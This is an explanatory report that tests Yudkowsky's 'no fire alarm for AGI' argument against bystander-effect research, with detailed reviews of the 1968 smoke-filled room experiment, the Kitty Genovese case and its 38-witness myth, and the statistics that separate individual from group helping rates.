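# The smoke-filled room experiment and what bystander research says about responding to signs of AGI

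## The claim about AGI and the concepts needed to test it

In 1968 the social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Most students who sat alone reported it, but most of those who had company did not. The study became a classic demonstration of the bystander effect, and psychologists have cited it ever since in work on accidents, assaults and medical emergencies. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence argue that people will fail to respond to signs of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the same reasons that the students failed to report the smoke.

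The best-known version of the claim comes from *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky argues that the students had evidence of a fire but were afraid of looking panicky, so each tried to appear calm while glancing at the others, who were doing the same. A fire alarm is, on Yudkowsky's account, weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it creates common knowledge that it is time to leave. Everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it, so people can walk out without embarrassment. Yudkowsky predicts that AGI will have no such alarm. Any sign short of AGI itself will be "arguable", and people who wait for an undisputed one will keep feeling that it is too early to act until it is too late to help much.

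This argument combines a forecast with a psychological claim. The forecast is that no undisputed sign of AGI will come in time. Yudkowsky bases it on the history of technologies such as powered flight and nuclear energy, and experiments with smoke can't help us judge it. The psychological claim, which bystander research can test, is that without an undisputed sign, people who are privately worried will hold back because of what others might think.

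### What AGI means

In this report, AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though there is no generally agreed definition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that it is hard to tell how close AGI is because it is unclear how to measure general intelligence, and offers a different framework.

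The disagreement became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test to support his statement. Tests would not have settled the matter quickly, because scores can depend on the set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI agent must work out the goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions, the same model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The Australian magazine Information Age (2026) headlined its report *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*. The disagreement so far fits Yudkowsky's forecast that the signs of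 AGI would be arguable.

### The bystander effect and its three usual explanations

The bystander effect is the finding that people are less likely to act in an emergency when others are present, or when they believe others are. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011), a review that pooled the research, describes many studies that show it. People who do help also take longer to decide when others are present, according to *Booze, Bars, and Bystander Behavior* (van Bommel, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2016), a study of helping among drinkers in Amsterdam. Psychologists usually give three explanations for the effect, which can operate together.

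Pluralistic ignorance occurs when each person is privately unsure or worried but takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. For example, a lecturer asks if there are any questions, and half the class is lost but nobody raises a hand, so each lost student concludes that everyone else has understood.

Diffusion of responsibility means that each person feels less duty to act when others could act instead. For example, forty households on a road may all know that a street lamp is broken, yet it stays dark for a month because each household assumes another has called the council.

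Evaluation apprehension is reluctance to act for fear of looking foolish to others. Van Bommel and colleagues give the example of a man in a crowded restaurant who coughs loudly and turns red. A diner who suspects he is choking may stay seated because the man might only have a fever and a cough, and trying to rescue him would then be embarrassing. Bystanders may also worry that onlookers will connect whoever steps in with the cause of the trouble, and a waiter might hang back for that reason.

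Pluralistic ignorance changes what a person believes, while evaluation apprehension makes them more reluctant to act on what they already believe. Yudkowsky uses the term "pluralistic ignorance", but much of what he describes is evaluation apprehension, since he traces the failure to act to "the reluctance to be seen looking foolish". The two call for different remedies. A way to report danger anonymously would remove the embarrassment, but it would not help a student who has looked round the room and sincerely concluded that the smoke is harmless. That student needs to learn what the others privately think.

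Experimenters can partly separate the explanations by controlling what bystanders see of one another. Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, uses a distinction that Latané and Steve Nida drew in a 1981 review between bystanders who can see or talk to one another and bystanders who sit apart and know only that others are there. Latané and Nida argued that only diffusion of responsibility can hold back people who sit apart, because they cannot see anyone's face and nobody is watching them. Yudkowsky's argument is about people who watch one another, so experiments in which bystanders sit apart provide rather little evidence about it.

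### Individual likelihood and group likelihood

The bystander effect concerns the individual likelihood, the chance that a given bystander acts. Someone lying injured on a pavement cares more about the group likelihood, the chance that at least one bystander acts. Researchers and textbooks often confuse the two. Stalder found that some textbooks define the bystander effect as a reduced chance of receiving help, which is a different claim and needs different evidence. Latané knew the difference and wrote of a "purely mechanical potential for getting more help with more people". *Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, quotes this remark in arguing that fifty years of research had left the victim's side largely unexamined.

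A fair judgement of a group needs a yardstick. The usual one is the independence baseline, the group likelihood to expect if bystanders did not influence one another. Suppose that a person alone acts with probability p. That person fails to act with probability 1 − p, and n people who take no notice of one another all fail to act with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them acts is what remains:

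1 − (1 − p)^n

In a hypothetical case, a cyclist falls in a park, and a lone passer-by would stop to help 60% of the time. With four passers-by, the independence baseline for at least one stopping is 1 − 0.4^4, or about 97%. If the presence of others halves each person's chance of stopping to 30%, but the four still decide independently, the chance that at least one stops is 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76%. The cyclist is still more likely to get help from four passers-by than from one, even though each person is half as likely to stop. Each person's chance would have to fall below about 20% for the group to be less likely to help than a lone passer-by.

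The 76% figure holds only if the four people decide separately, and under pluralistic ignorance they don't. People who take their cue from one another tend to stop together or walk on together. In the extreme case, where either all four stop or none does, the likelihood that at least one person stops is no higher than the likelihood for each individual.

| Who sees the cyclist fall | Individual likelihood | Group likelihood |
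|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 60% | 60% |
| Four people who do not influence one another (the baseline) | 60% | 97% |
| Four people, each half as willing, deciding separately | 30% | 76% |
| Four people, each half as willing, who all stop or all walk on | 30% | 30% |

Many of the experiments put one real participant among confederates, people who pose as participants but follow the experimenter's instructions. Only one person in such a group is free to act, so researchers can't observe a group likelihood. As Stalder explains, Latané and Nida used the formula to estimate one. Their estimates therefore assume that people decide separately.

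The pattern in the cyclist's case occurs in real life. Stalder looked at three studies in which students received requests for help from another student by email or over the internet. As the number of recipients rose, each recipient became less likely to help, but the student who asked became more likely to get help from someone.

### The five-step model

Latané and Darley also divided helping into five steps. A bystander who stops at any step gives no help, as the example of the man coughing in the restaurant can illustrate.

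1. Notice the event. A diner deep in conversation never hears the coughing.
2. Interpret it as an emergency. The diner hears it, sees that nobody else has looked up, and decides that some wine has gone down the wrong way.
3. Take responsibility. The diner is sure that the man is choking but leaves him to the waiter, who is nearer.
4. Know what to do. The diner feels bound to help and has no idea how to clear a blocked airway.
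5. Act. The diner knows the technique and stays seated all the same, afraid of making a scene or of doing it badly.

Small losses at each step add up. If four in five people get past each of the five steps, only about a third (0.8^5) complete them all. An observer across the room would have trouble telling which step stopped the diner, who stays seated in every case, so a count of the people who did nothing doesn't show why they did nothing.

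Researchers have also applied the model to situations other than sudden emergencies. In *Empowering bystanders*, Borthakur, Crockett and colleagues (2026) adapt it to bullying in universities, where witnesses may not know what counts as evidence or where to take it, and fear for their careers if they speak. Their adaptation is a conceptual model that they did not test. Still, an AI researcher with misgivings about an employer's plans is probably more like these witnesses than like a student in a smoky room.

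### What would support the claim, and what would count against it

Reviewers who pool bystander experiments often report Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. A negative value here means that people help less when others are present. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 in either direction is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large.

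A large, repeatable bystander effect in ambiguous emergencies, meaning events that a reasonable person could take for harmless, would support the claim about AGI, because Yudkowsky expects the signs of AGI to be ambiguous. The support would be stronger if real groups, whose members could all see one another, did worse than a person alone and then began to act once somebody made it respectable, as a fire alarm does, with no new evidence of danger. Evidence from AI researchers would be better still. If they admitted to more alarm in anonymous surveys than in front of colleagues, and spoke up soon after respected colleagues did, it would be hard to deny that something like the smoke-filled room effect was influencing them.

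The claim would be weaker if the effect shrank as the danger grew, or if it shrank among people who know one another and can talk, as AI researchers have been able to do for years. It would also be weaker if people who think about AGI alone did no more about it than people in groups. Their inaction would then need another explanation. They might have weighed the evidence and concluded that AGI is distant or harmless, or they might be worried but know of nothing useful to do. People in either position are not behaving as Yudkowsky says the students did, so the fact that few people are acting is weak evidence for the claim.

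Evidence that somebody nearly always steps forward is harder to apply to AGI, because its relevance depends on how many people or institutions must act. One student who reports smoke protects everyone in the room. If a single engineer's warning could do the same for AGI, the group likelihood, meaning the chance that at least one person acts, would be the right measure, and a moderate bystander effect might do little harm. But if an adequate response needs most laboratories or most governments to act, the individual likelihood, meaning the chance that any given one acts, matters much more, because a few early volunteers will not make up for the rest.

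## The murder of Kitty Genovese and the thirty-eight witnesses

Latané and Darley began their experiments because of a newspaper story. Early on 13 March 1964, Winston Moseley stabbed Kitty Genovese, a 28-year-old bar manager, as she walked home from her car in Kew Gardens, a quiet part of Queens, New York. The New York Times gave the murder four paragraphs. Two weeks later it ran a front-page story about her neighbours.

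Martin Gansberg (1964), in *Thirty-Eight Who Saw Murder Didn't Call the Police*, wrote that 38 law-abiding citizens had watched a killer attack a woman three separate times over more than half an hour. Twice their voices and bedroom lights scared him off, and twice he came back. Nobody telephoned the police during the attack, Gansberg wrote, and one witness did so once Genovese was dead. (The headline in the printed paper said 37, presumably to leave out the person who called.)

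Darley and Latané retold this story at the start of their 1968 paper on the seizure experiment, in which students heard someone apparently having a fit over an intercom. In their version, which leaves out the one late call Gansberg reported, at least 38 people observed the attack from their apartments, but none came out to help or even picked up a telephone. Darley and Latané doubted commentators' explanations, such as moral decay and alienation, and pointed instead to the witnesses' situation. Each witness could see lights and figures in other windows, and so knew that others were watching, but could not tell how they were reacting.

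### What the neighbours saw and heard

*The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* (Manning, Levine and Collins, 2007) compared the story with the trial record and the research of Joseph De May, a lawyer and long-time resident of Kew Gardens. It concluded that the evidence supports none of the story's three main elements: that there were 38 witnesses, that they watched from their windows throughout, and that they did nothing.

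The account of thirty-eight witnesses is doubtful largely because of where the attacks happened. There were two attacks, not three. The first took place on Austin Street, opposite a ten-storey apartment house called the Mowbray, and De May estimates that it lasted only minutes. The second was longer and took place in a hallway at the back of Genovese's building, where only one known witness could have seen it.

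Prosecutors called five neighbours at the trial in June 1964, and three of them had seen Moseley and Genovese together. De May has posted their testimony on the local history website Old Kew Gardens, in *Excerpts from the Trial Transcript of People v. Moseley*. Robert Mozer, on the seventh floor of the Mowbray, woke to a voice saying "Help me" and saw a man bending over a kneeling woman. Mozer shouted, and the man ran away "like a scared jack rabbit". The woman then stood up, looked around and walked round the corner out of sight. Mozer could reasonably have thought his shout had worked. Manning and colleagues similarly argue that people who reason backwards from the death lose sight of how things looked at the time.

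Irene Frost, another resident of the Mowbray, testified that she heard a shriek, looked out and saw a man and a woman standing close together, "not fighting or anything", and went back to bed. Manning and colleagues quote this part of her testimony to show how hard it was to recognise a murder. They do not quote the next part, which appears in the Old Kew Gardens transcript. A second scream brought Frost back to the window, where she heard the woman call out, "I have been stabbed," and watched her get up, walk along the side of the building and disappear behind it.

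Samuel Koshkin's testimony also makes it harder to clear the neighbours entirely. From a sixth-floor window further along the street, he saw a man hurry to a car and back it round a corner. About five minutes later the man returned in a different hat, looked into a doorway and the railway station, and went behind the building, according to the Old Kew Gardens transcript. The prosecutor did not ask Koshkin whether he had called anyone.

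A few people saw or heard enough to be seriously alarmed, but most of the others probably had much less to go on. The Times article *Kitty, 40 Years Later* (Rasenberger, 2004) reports De May's observation that nearly all of them had been asleep, with their windows shut against the cold. Many said they took the noise for a lovers' quarrel or for drunks from a nearby bar. The bar had a reputation for trouble and, by one report, had closed early that night because of a fight.

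Charles Skoller, who helped prosecute Moseley, was less forgiving. He told Rasenberger that investigators found only about half a dozen usable witnesses who saw what was going on, but that more than 38 people might have heard the screams. He also said that anyone who heard them must have known a vicious crime was under way, which seems too strong. Sophie Farrar, the neighbour across the hall who later ran to help Genovese, heard a scream, went to the window, saw nothing, heard nothing more and went back to bed.

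### The calls to the police and the neighbour who came

Karl Ross, who lived at the top of the stairs, was the only witness to the second attack. He opened his door, saw what was happening and shut it again. When detectives asked why, he said, "I didn't want to get involved," the answer that made the case famous. Kevin Cook, who wrote a book on the murder, recounts this in KPBS's *What Really Happened The Night Kitty Genovese Was Murdered?* (2014). Ross's conduct is poor evidence for the bystander effect, though, because no other onlookers were with him at the door, and he may simply have been frightened.

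Ross then telephoned Farrar, roughly fifteen minutes after the first scream. Farrar testified that she ran down to the hallway and found Genovese alive and moaning, according to the Old Kew Gardens transcript. She had to force open a wedged door, without knowing whether the attacker had gone, and held Genovese until the ambulance arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The urban legend of Kitty Genovese and the 38 witnesses* (2020). Accounts differ on whether Farrar rang the police herself or shouted to a neighbour to do it. Genovese died on the way to hospital.

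Whether anyone called the police after the first attack is harder to establish. Michael Hoffman, who was 15 at the time and later became a New York police officer, swore in a 2003 affidavit that his father had called them. According to the account reproduced by Old Kew Gardens, his father spent at least five minutes on the phone, mostly waiting for a connection, and reported that a woman had been beaten but was up and "staggering around". Other residents have made similar claims. Newsday reported in 1995 that police had admitted soon after the murder that they received several calls, but had said that the caller hung up before giving any information.

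These are mostly memories recounted decades later by people with a reason to defend the neighbourhood, and Cook says the police did not log the Hoffman call. Manning and colleagues do not think these accounts settle the matter. But an early call that got no response is quite plausible. New York had no 911 number in 1964, callers usually had to identify themselves, and within three weeks of the murder the police commissioner acknowledged many complaints about delays. A report that a woman had been hit and had then walked away would not have sounded like a murder. Skoller, however, maintained that response times were excellent.

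Cook also mentions a wife who told her husband that thirty people must have called the police by then. If she did say this, it is a very clear example of diffusion of responsibility, and none of the corrections affects it.

### Where the number came from

Ten days after the murder, A. M. Rosenthal, the Times's metropolitan editor, had lunch with the police commissioner, Michael Murphy, who mentioned the 38 witnesses and called the case "one for the books". Rosenthal gave the story to Gansberg, who was new to reporting. Cook later found a file of the first police interviews, which covered 49 people. Some entries recorded two or three members of the same household, and Cook makes the sensible guess that an official got 38 by counting entries instead of people. If he is right, 38 was never the number of people who saw the attack. Manning and colleagues add that nobody has produced a list of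 the 38.

The Times quietly began to soften the claim almost at once. Its trial reports that June referred to 38 people who had "seen or heard" the attack. One report also noted the discrepancy between two attacks and three, which Old Kew Gardens' *Kitty Genovese* traces to what detectives had told a reporter in March. Rosenthal's 1964 book divided the 38 into about eighteen who saw or heard each attack and twenty who saw or heard one. By that count, there might have been very few eyewitnesses. Yet in February 2004 Rosenthal was still defending the original article to Rasenberger, including the word "watched". A month later, according to Old Kew Gardens, he told a public forum that no one at the paper had ever said there were 38 eyewitnesses.

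The Times made its fullest concessions in 2016. An editor's note on the original article now warns that later reporting has called "significant elements" of it into question. Moseley died that year, and his Times obituary, reprinted in the Bend Bulletin as *His killing of Genovese shocked the nation* (2016), called the article flawed. It said the article had "grossly exaggerated" the number of witnesses and what they had perceived, and acknowledged that there were two attacks and that two people called the police afterwards. But the obituary also got the age of Farrar, the neighbour who held Genovese, wrong. It described her as a 70-year-old woman, when she was in her thirties in 1964 and died in 2020 at 92.

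### Why the experiments do not depend on the story

Whether the experiments are sound does not depend on whether the story that inspired them was true, and Manning and colleagues say they are not disputing the experiments. Latané and Darley took from the murder the idea that the presence of others might itself hold people back. They tested it by staging emergencies and comparing people who were alone with people who had company. What Frost or Koshkin saw in Queens has no bearing on whether students in company reported smoke less often than students alone. The experiments may still have faults of their own.

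Even if every word of the original story had been true, it could not have demonstrated the bystander effect, because it offered no comparison with a lone witness. Rosenthal believed that each of the 38 might have done the same alone, and nothing in the story ruled that out. The large number of witnesses did make this hard to believe. Suppose each witness, if alone, would have had only a 10% chance of calling the police. If the 38 acted independently, the chance of at least one call would be 1 − 0.9^38, or about 98%, so total silence would be very surprising unless something about the group was suppressing calls. With six witnesses, the chance falls to about 47%, and silence would need no special explanation.

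Latané (2014), in *The "Myth" of Kitty Genovese*, confirms that the research began this way. Latané, Darley and three other colleagues doubted that 38 people had failed to act by coincidence, and suspected that the number "may have contributed to making it happen". Latané also defends the story, arguing that the real myth was Rosenthal's diagnosis of apathy, not the claim that some three dozen people heard screams and failed to report them. As evidence against apathy, Latané points out that the police caught Moseley because a neighbour in a similar area reported a burglary. The distinction is useful, but Latané is too lenient about the witness count. A scientist can reasonably start from a false number, but nobody should keep citing it as a real-life example of the result.

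Some people who corrected the story also drew too much from the experiments. Rasenberger wrote that Genovese would have been better off with one witness than with 38, and Cook said much the same. Both confused the chance that a given witness helps with the chance that at least one does.

Yudkowsky's argument about AGI draws on the smoke experiment, so the debunking of the Genovese story does not directly weaken it. The argument does lose a famous example from outside the laboratory, and the corrected case is a weak replacement. The scene was ambiguous, but the neighbours were in separate apartments, mostly in the dark, and could hardly have been reassured by seeing one another look calm.

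### The story as a parable

Manning and colleagues were more concerned with the errors' effect on psychology than with the errors themselves. They examined ten popular undergraduate textbooks, and all ten told the story, gave the impression that Genovese died in the street where others could see, and said that nobody intervened or called the police until she was dead. They suspect that textbook writers rely on secondary sources and like to keep a good story simple.

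Manning and colleagues call the story of the thirty-eight witnesses a parable, a reversed Good Samaritan story whose moral is that groups are dangerous. Earlier writers had feared what crowds might do, and after 1964 psychologists could also fear that crowds would do nothing. Manning and colleagues argue that the parable made researchers slow to ask when a group makes help more likely. They name two exceptions. Darley and two colleagues found in 1973 that bystanders who could communicate did not show the usual inhibition, and a 1983 study suggested that letting a group become more cohesive before an emergency could prevent that inhibition. Few other researchers followed up on these studies. Manning and colleagues also cite the psychologist Frances Cherry, who objected that the experimenters had taken the number of bystanders from the Genovese case as their subject and left out a man's violence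 against a woman.

This is plausible but difficult to prove, since nobody can rerun fifty years of psychology without the story. Darley knew the story as well as anyone and still ran the 1973 study. A more mundane explanation may be that putting strangers in a room is much easier than creating a group whose members care about one another.

The psychologist Brock objected in 2008 that the story had had "negligible scholarly impact". Manning, Levine and Collins (2008), in *The legacy of the 38 witnesses*, replied that many thousands of students and researchers had read it. That readership is a good reason to correct the textbooks, but it doesn't show that the story influenced research. A later textbook caption, Macmillan's *The Murder Scene*, acknowledges that there may have been fewer than 38 witnesses but cites Brock for the view that the "essential story is true", because many people heard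 the screams and no one stepped forward. Many people probably did hear the screams, but the claim that no one stepped forward is wrong, since Mozer shouted and Farrar went down to the hallway. Later studies of security-camera footage of public conflicts found that such interventions are common.

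## The smoke-filled room experiment of 1968

Genovese's neighbours were in separate apartments and could see little of how the others were reacting. For the smoke experiment, Latané and Darley put people in the same room to learn how bystanders affect one another when they can see each other's faces. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), they argued that most emergencies begin as ambiguous events. Smoke from a building, for example, may come from a fire or a leaking steam pipe. When people are uncertain, each can be misled by the others' calm, an effect called pluralistic ignorance.

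Latané and Darley predicted that a person sitting with strangers who ignored the smoke would ignore it too. They also predicted that three ordinary people, with no instructions to stay calm, would lead one another into the same inaction without speaking. The second prediction matters more outside the laboratory, where bystanders are not actors told how to react.

### The procedure

Latané and Darley telephoned male students living in Columbia University residences and invited them to an interview about the problems of life at an urban university. The participants included undergraduate, graduate and professional students. When a student arrived, a secretary or a sign directed him to a small waiting room with a posted request to fill in a preliminary questionnaire.

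Once the participant had finished two pages, the experimenter began to blow white smoke into the room through a small vent in the wall. (In Yudkowsky's *Bystander Apathy*, it comes from under the door.) The smoke came in irregular puffs until the trial ended. According to the encyclopaedia article *Bystander intervention and social psychology* by Nida (2024), who co-wrote the 1981 review with Latané, within four minutes there was enough smoke to interfere with vision and breathing.

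The smoke was a haze of titanium dioxide, a white powder, which the experimenters made by passing damp air through a container of titanium tetrachloride. That reaction also gives off hydrogen chloride, an irritant, which may be why some students coughed and rubbed their eyes. The haze looked like smoke from across the room, but it was not hot and would not have smelled of burning wood or paper. A student who sniffed at the vent had some reason to doubt that there was a fire.

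The experimenters watched through a one-way window mostly hidden by a large sign on the students' side. A student counted as reporting the smoke if he left the room and told somebody, who assured him that it would be taken care of. The experimenter ended the trial if nobody had reported the smoke within six minutes of first noticing it, so a student who would have gone for help in the seventh minute was counted as not reporting it.

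Twenty-four students faced the smoke alone. Another ten each sat with two confederates, who stared at the smoke briefly, shrugged and went back to their questionnaires, waving it away when it got in their eyes. If the student spoke to them, they answered "I dunno", and no student kept the conversation going. The last 24 students sat in eight groups of three, with no confederates. Most were strangers, although in two groups somebody knew another member by sight. They had arrived at slightly different times, each had his own form to fill in, and they barely spoke.

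The confederates let the experimenters show every student the same calm behaviour, but it is rather odd for two people to shrug at stinging smoke. The groups of three students were closer to ordinary life, but it was somewhat harder to work out who had influenced whom.

### What the students did

A typical student on his own looked up soon after the smoke appeared, gave a slight start and hesitated, sometimes going back to his form for a moment. Then he usually walked over to the vent, sniffed the smoke, waved a hand in it or felt its temperature, hesitated again, and went out to tell someone. Nobody panicked. More than half of the lone students reported the smoke within two minutes of noticing it, and 18 of the 24 eventually did.

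Only one of the ten students who sat with confederates reported the smoke. The other nine kept working on their questionnaires as it filled the room. They coughed, rubbed their eyes and opened the window, so they had clearly noticed it.

In five of the eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke. One student in each of the other three groups did. Only one of these reports came in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant, and the other two came in the last two minutes. Being in a group delayed reporting as well as preventing it, and more groups might have reported the smoke if the experimenters had let it run for longer. All 18 lone students who reported the smoke had done so by the fourth minute. The other six stayed until the end without reporting it, even though nobody else was there to reassure or embarrass them.

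| Condition | Number tested | Reported the smoke | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 24 students | 18 students (75%) | 53% to 90% |
| With two passive confederates | 10 students | 1 student (10%) | 0.3% to 45% |
| Three real participants | 8 groups | 3 groups (38%) | 9% to 76% |

The last column gives exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals, which are calculated directly from the binomial distribution and suit small samples. Each interval covers, roughly, the true rates that could easily have produced the observed count. The intervals are very wide. The 10% figure is based on one man out of ten, and the true rate could be more than four times as high, though popular accounts often repeat 10% as if it were a fixed fact about human behavior.

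The students in company were also slower to notice the smoke. Of those who sat alone, 63% noticed it within five seconds, against 26% of those who had company. In company, the first real participant to notice it typically took 20 seconds. Latané and Darley, who had not expected this, suggested that a student on his own lets his eyes wander, while a student among strangers keeps them on his paper so as not to seem nosy. Politeness can apparently keep people from noticing an event, which is the first of the five steps. The delay in noticing does not explain the low rate of reporting, however, because the experimenters started the clock when the student noticed the smoke.

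### Comparing three people with one

A group of three has three chances to produce a report, so comparing 38% with 75% understates how much the students held one another back. The independence baseline corrects for this. For three students who each have a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, it is:

1 − (1 − 0.75)^3 ≈ 0.984

So over 98% of the groups should have reported the smoke, but only 38% did. The gap is far too large for the small samples to explain. Even if the lone students were unusually alert and the true rate for a student alone was only 53%, the bottom of its interval, the expected rate for groups would still be about 90%. The chance of five or more groups out of eight failing to report would then be about one in 2,000.

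The gap between lone students and those with confederates is nearly as statistically reliable. Latané and Darley calculated that a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 500 times if the confederates had no effect. So there is good evidence that company made each student less likely to act.

The evidence that a group is less likely to act than one person alone is much weaker. This is the claim people remember, and *Bystander Apathy* makes it part of the definition of the bystander effect. It depends on comparing the 18 of 24 lone students who reported the smoke with the three of eight groups in which someone did. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, chance alone would produce a gap at least that improbable about 9% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold. Latané and Darley did get below 5% by comparing how long the reports took, which uses more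 of the data. The finding may well be right, but eight groups are limited evidence for it.

A second comparison causes trouble for people who quote the percentages side by side. The figures of 75%, 38% and 10% look like a staircase, as if real strangers inhibited people somewhat and confederates inhibited them a great deal more. But the 10% is a rate for individuals and the 38% is a rate for groups. Latané and Darley put them on the same footing by asking how often at least one of three people would report if each had the 10% chance of a student sitting with confederates:

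1 − (1 − 0.10)^3 ≈ 0.27

They compared this .27 with the .37 they observed in the real groups (three-eighths, which they round to 38% elsewhere) and found no significant difference. Conversely, if three people decide separately, each needs only about a 14.5% chance of reporting, which is close to 10%, for the group to reach three-eighths.

Latané and Darley had predicted that ordinary strangers would hold each other back even without confederates, and the corrected figures fit that prediction. But the figures don't show that strangers inhibit people as much as confederates do. Only one of the ten students in the confederate condition reported the smoke, so the corrected figure for that condition could be anything from about 1% to 83%, and almost any result from the eight groups would have counted as "not significantly different".

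Later researchers sometimes confuse the rate for groups with the rate for individuals. Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, write that 38% of the participants who sat with other participants reported the smoke. The correct figure is three of 24 students, or 12.5%. Even that slightly understates the students' willingness to report, because once one member of a group had gone to report the smoke, the other two had no reason to follow.

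### What the students said afterwards

When the six minutes were up, an interviewer took the student to an office, apologised for the wait and asked whether the student had had any difficulty with the questionnaire. Most students then mentioned the smoke without being asked about it. The interviewer acted mildly surprised and asked what had happened.

Students who had reported the smoke said it looked strange and they had not been sure whether it was dangerous. One had thought it might be steam but was worth checking. Students who had not reported it were also unsure what it was, but all said they had rejected the idea of a fire. Many had settled on steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Several took it for smog, which they supposed the experimenters had pumped in to imitate city life. Two students from different groups thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire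 honestly, and this did not seem to bother them. Others decided it must be some sort of experiment and put up with it.

Almost all the students who had been in a group said they had paid little or no attention to how the others reacted. This can't be true of most of them, given how differently the students who were alone behaved. Latané and Darley concluded that the students were either unaware of the influence or unwilling to admit it.

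### The rival explanations

Latané and Darley believed that the students had misread the situation because the people around them looked unconcerned. They acknowledged that confirming their predictions did not prove this explanation, and they considered three others.

The smoke threatened the students themselves, so those who were with others may have been less afraid. Earlier research on people by the psychologist Stanley Schachter, and Latané's work with rats, had found that company reduces fear even when it doesn't reduce the danger. Students may also have felt that three people could cope with a fire better than one.

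Alternatively, they may have been just as afraid but hidden it. American male undergraduates were expected to be brave, and the students may have been in something like a game of chicken, in which the first to get up would lose.

Latané and Darley thought both explanations plausible but set them aside because of the interviews. The students said that there was no fire. They did not describe a fire that failed to worry them or a danger they were determined to sit out. If they believed there was no fire, staying in their seats was sensible.

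Latané and Darley argued against the third candidate, diffusion of responsibility, mainly from the situation itself. In their other 1968 experiment, where a stranger seemed to be having a seizure, a student could leave the job of helping to someone else. But they wrote that it is hard to see how other people's presence could dilute a man's responsibility for saving himself. Diffusion also would not explain why so many students came up with harmless causes for the smoke, such as truth gas, since someone who expects his neighbour to report a fire can still believe there is one.

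The first part of this argument is weaker than it looks. One report would have protected everyone in the room, so a student in a group of three could stay safe by letting another student make it. Waiting a minute to see who would go first carried little risk, at least while the smoke was thin. The confederate condition is better evidence against diffusion of responsibility. Those students had watched both companions look at the smoke and shrug, and had little reason to expect either to report it, yet nine out of ten still stayed in the room.

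Latané and Darley concluded that the presence of others can hold people back in more than one way, not only by leading them to misread the situation. People in the seizure experiment could not see one another, so calm faces cannot have misled them. Nida treats diffusion of responsibility as the most powerful process overall, but still attributes the result of the smoke experiment to social influence.

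Two more recent experiments, which used a fire alarm instead of smoke, are relevant to the idea that company makes people less afraid. Kinateder and Warren tested 150 people at Brown University, half of them in a virtual copy of the laboratory. Participants were much less likely to leave when a confederate ignored the alarm (9 of 50 left) than when they were alone (26 of 50). Afterwards, both groups rated how much risk they had felt they were in, and their ratings did not differ reliably. This counts against the reduced-fear explanation. It is also a problem for Latané and Darley's explanation, because if a calm companion makes an event seem harmless, people who had one should have rated the risk lower. But this result is weak evidence, since the difference was close to statistical significance (p = 0.08) and participants rated the risk only after the alarm scenario was over.

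In *Physiological Arousal or Social Influence* (2026), Adetooto, Woo and colleagues had 22 people at Purdue University write about a frightening memory, then set off an alarm while wristbands recorded their heart rate, skin conductance and temperature. The confederate's behavior predicted whether participants left, but participants' bodily arousal did not. Everyone in the experiment had company, so it can't show whether company lowers fear. It suggests only tentatively, given the small sample, that fear may not be what makes people leave.

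### Whether the interviews can settle it

Latané and Darley's case against the first two rival explanations depends on believing the students' reports that they had seen no fire. But the researchers did not believe the same students' claim that nobody had influenced them, so they need a reason for trusting one answer and not the other.

Saying what you believed is different from saying why you believed it. A student may know that he took the smoke for steam but have no idea that he did so because two strangers stayed calm. In *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gathered evidence that people are often poor at explaining why, and they used the bystander experiments as one of their examples. They quote Latané and Darley's 1970 book, which reports that participants in each experiment were asked whether the other people present had influenced them. Latané and Darley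 wrote that they asked this "every way we knew how: subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly." The participants kept denying it. When Latané and Darley described the experiments to other people, they also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference to themselves or to anyone else.

The same thing happens when people have nothing to be ashamed of. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were identical. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No shopper mentioned position, and nearly all denied it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When people were stuck, Maier brushed against a cord as if by accident and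 set it swinging. They typically tied a weight to one cord and made it a pendulum within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose their test cases largely because they expected people to be wrong. They also note that bystanders have a motive to deny that other people influenced them, since the presence of others is an embarrassingly trivial reason for failing to help someone in distress. It is still unclear whether the students in the smoke-filled room were unaware of the influence or ashamed of it.

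Much of Latané and Darley's argument holds if we distinguish beliefs from their causes, but two problems remain. One is timing. The interviewer spoke to the students after they had sat in the smoke for six minutes, when they already had their own inaction to explain. A student might have stayed because he dreaded making a fuss, and only then persuaded himself that the smoke was steam. The harmless explanation would then be a result of sitting still, not the cause. Psychologists had already found that people bring their attitudes into line with what they have just done, without recognising the social pressure that made them do it.

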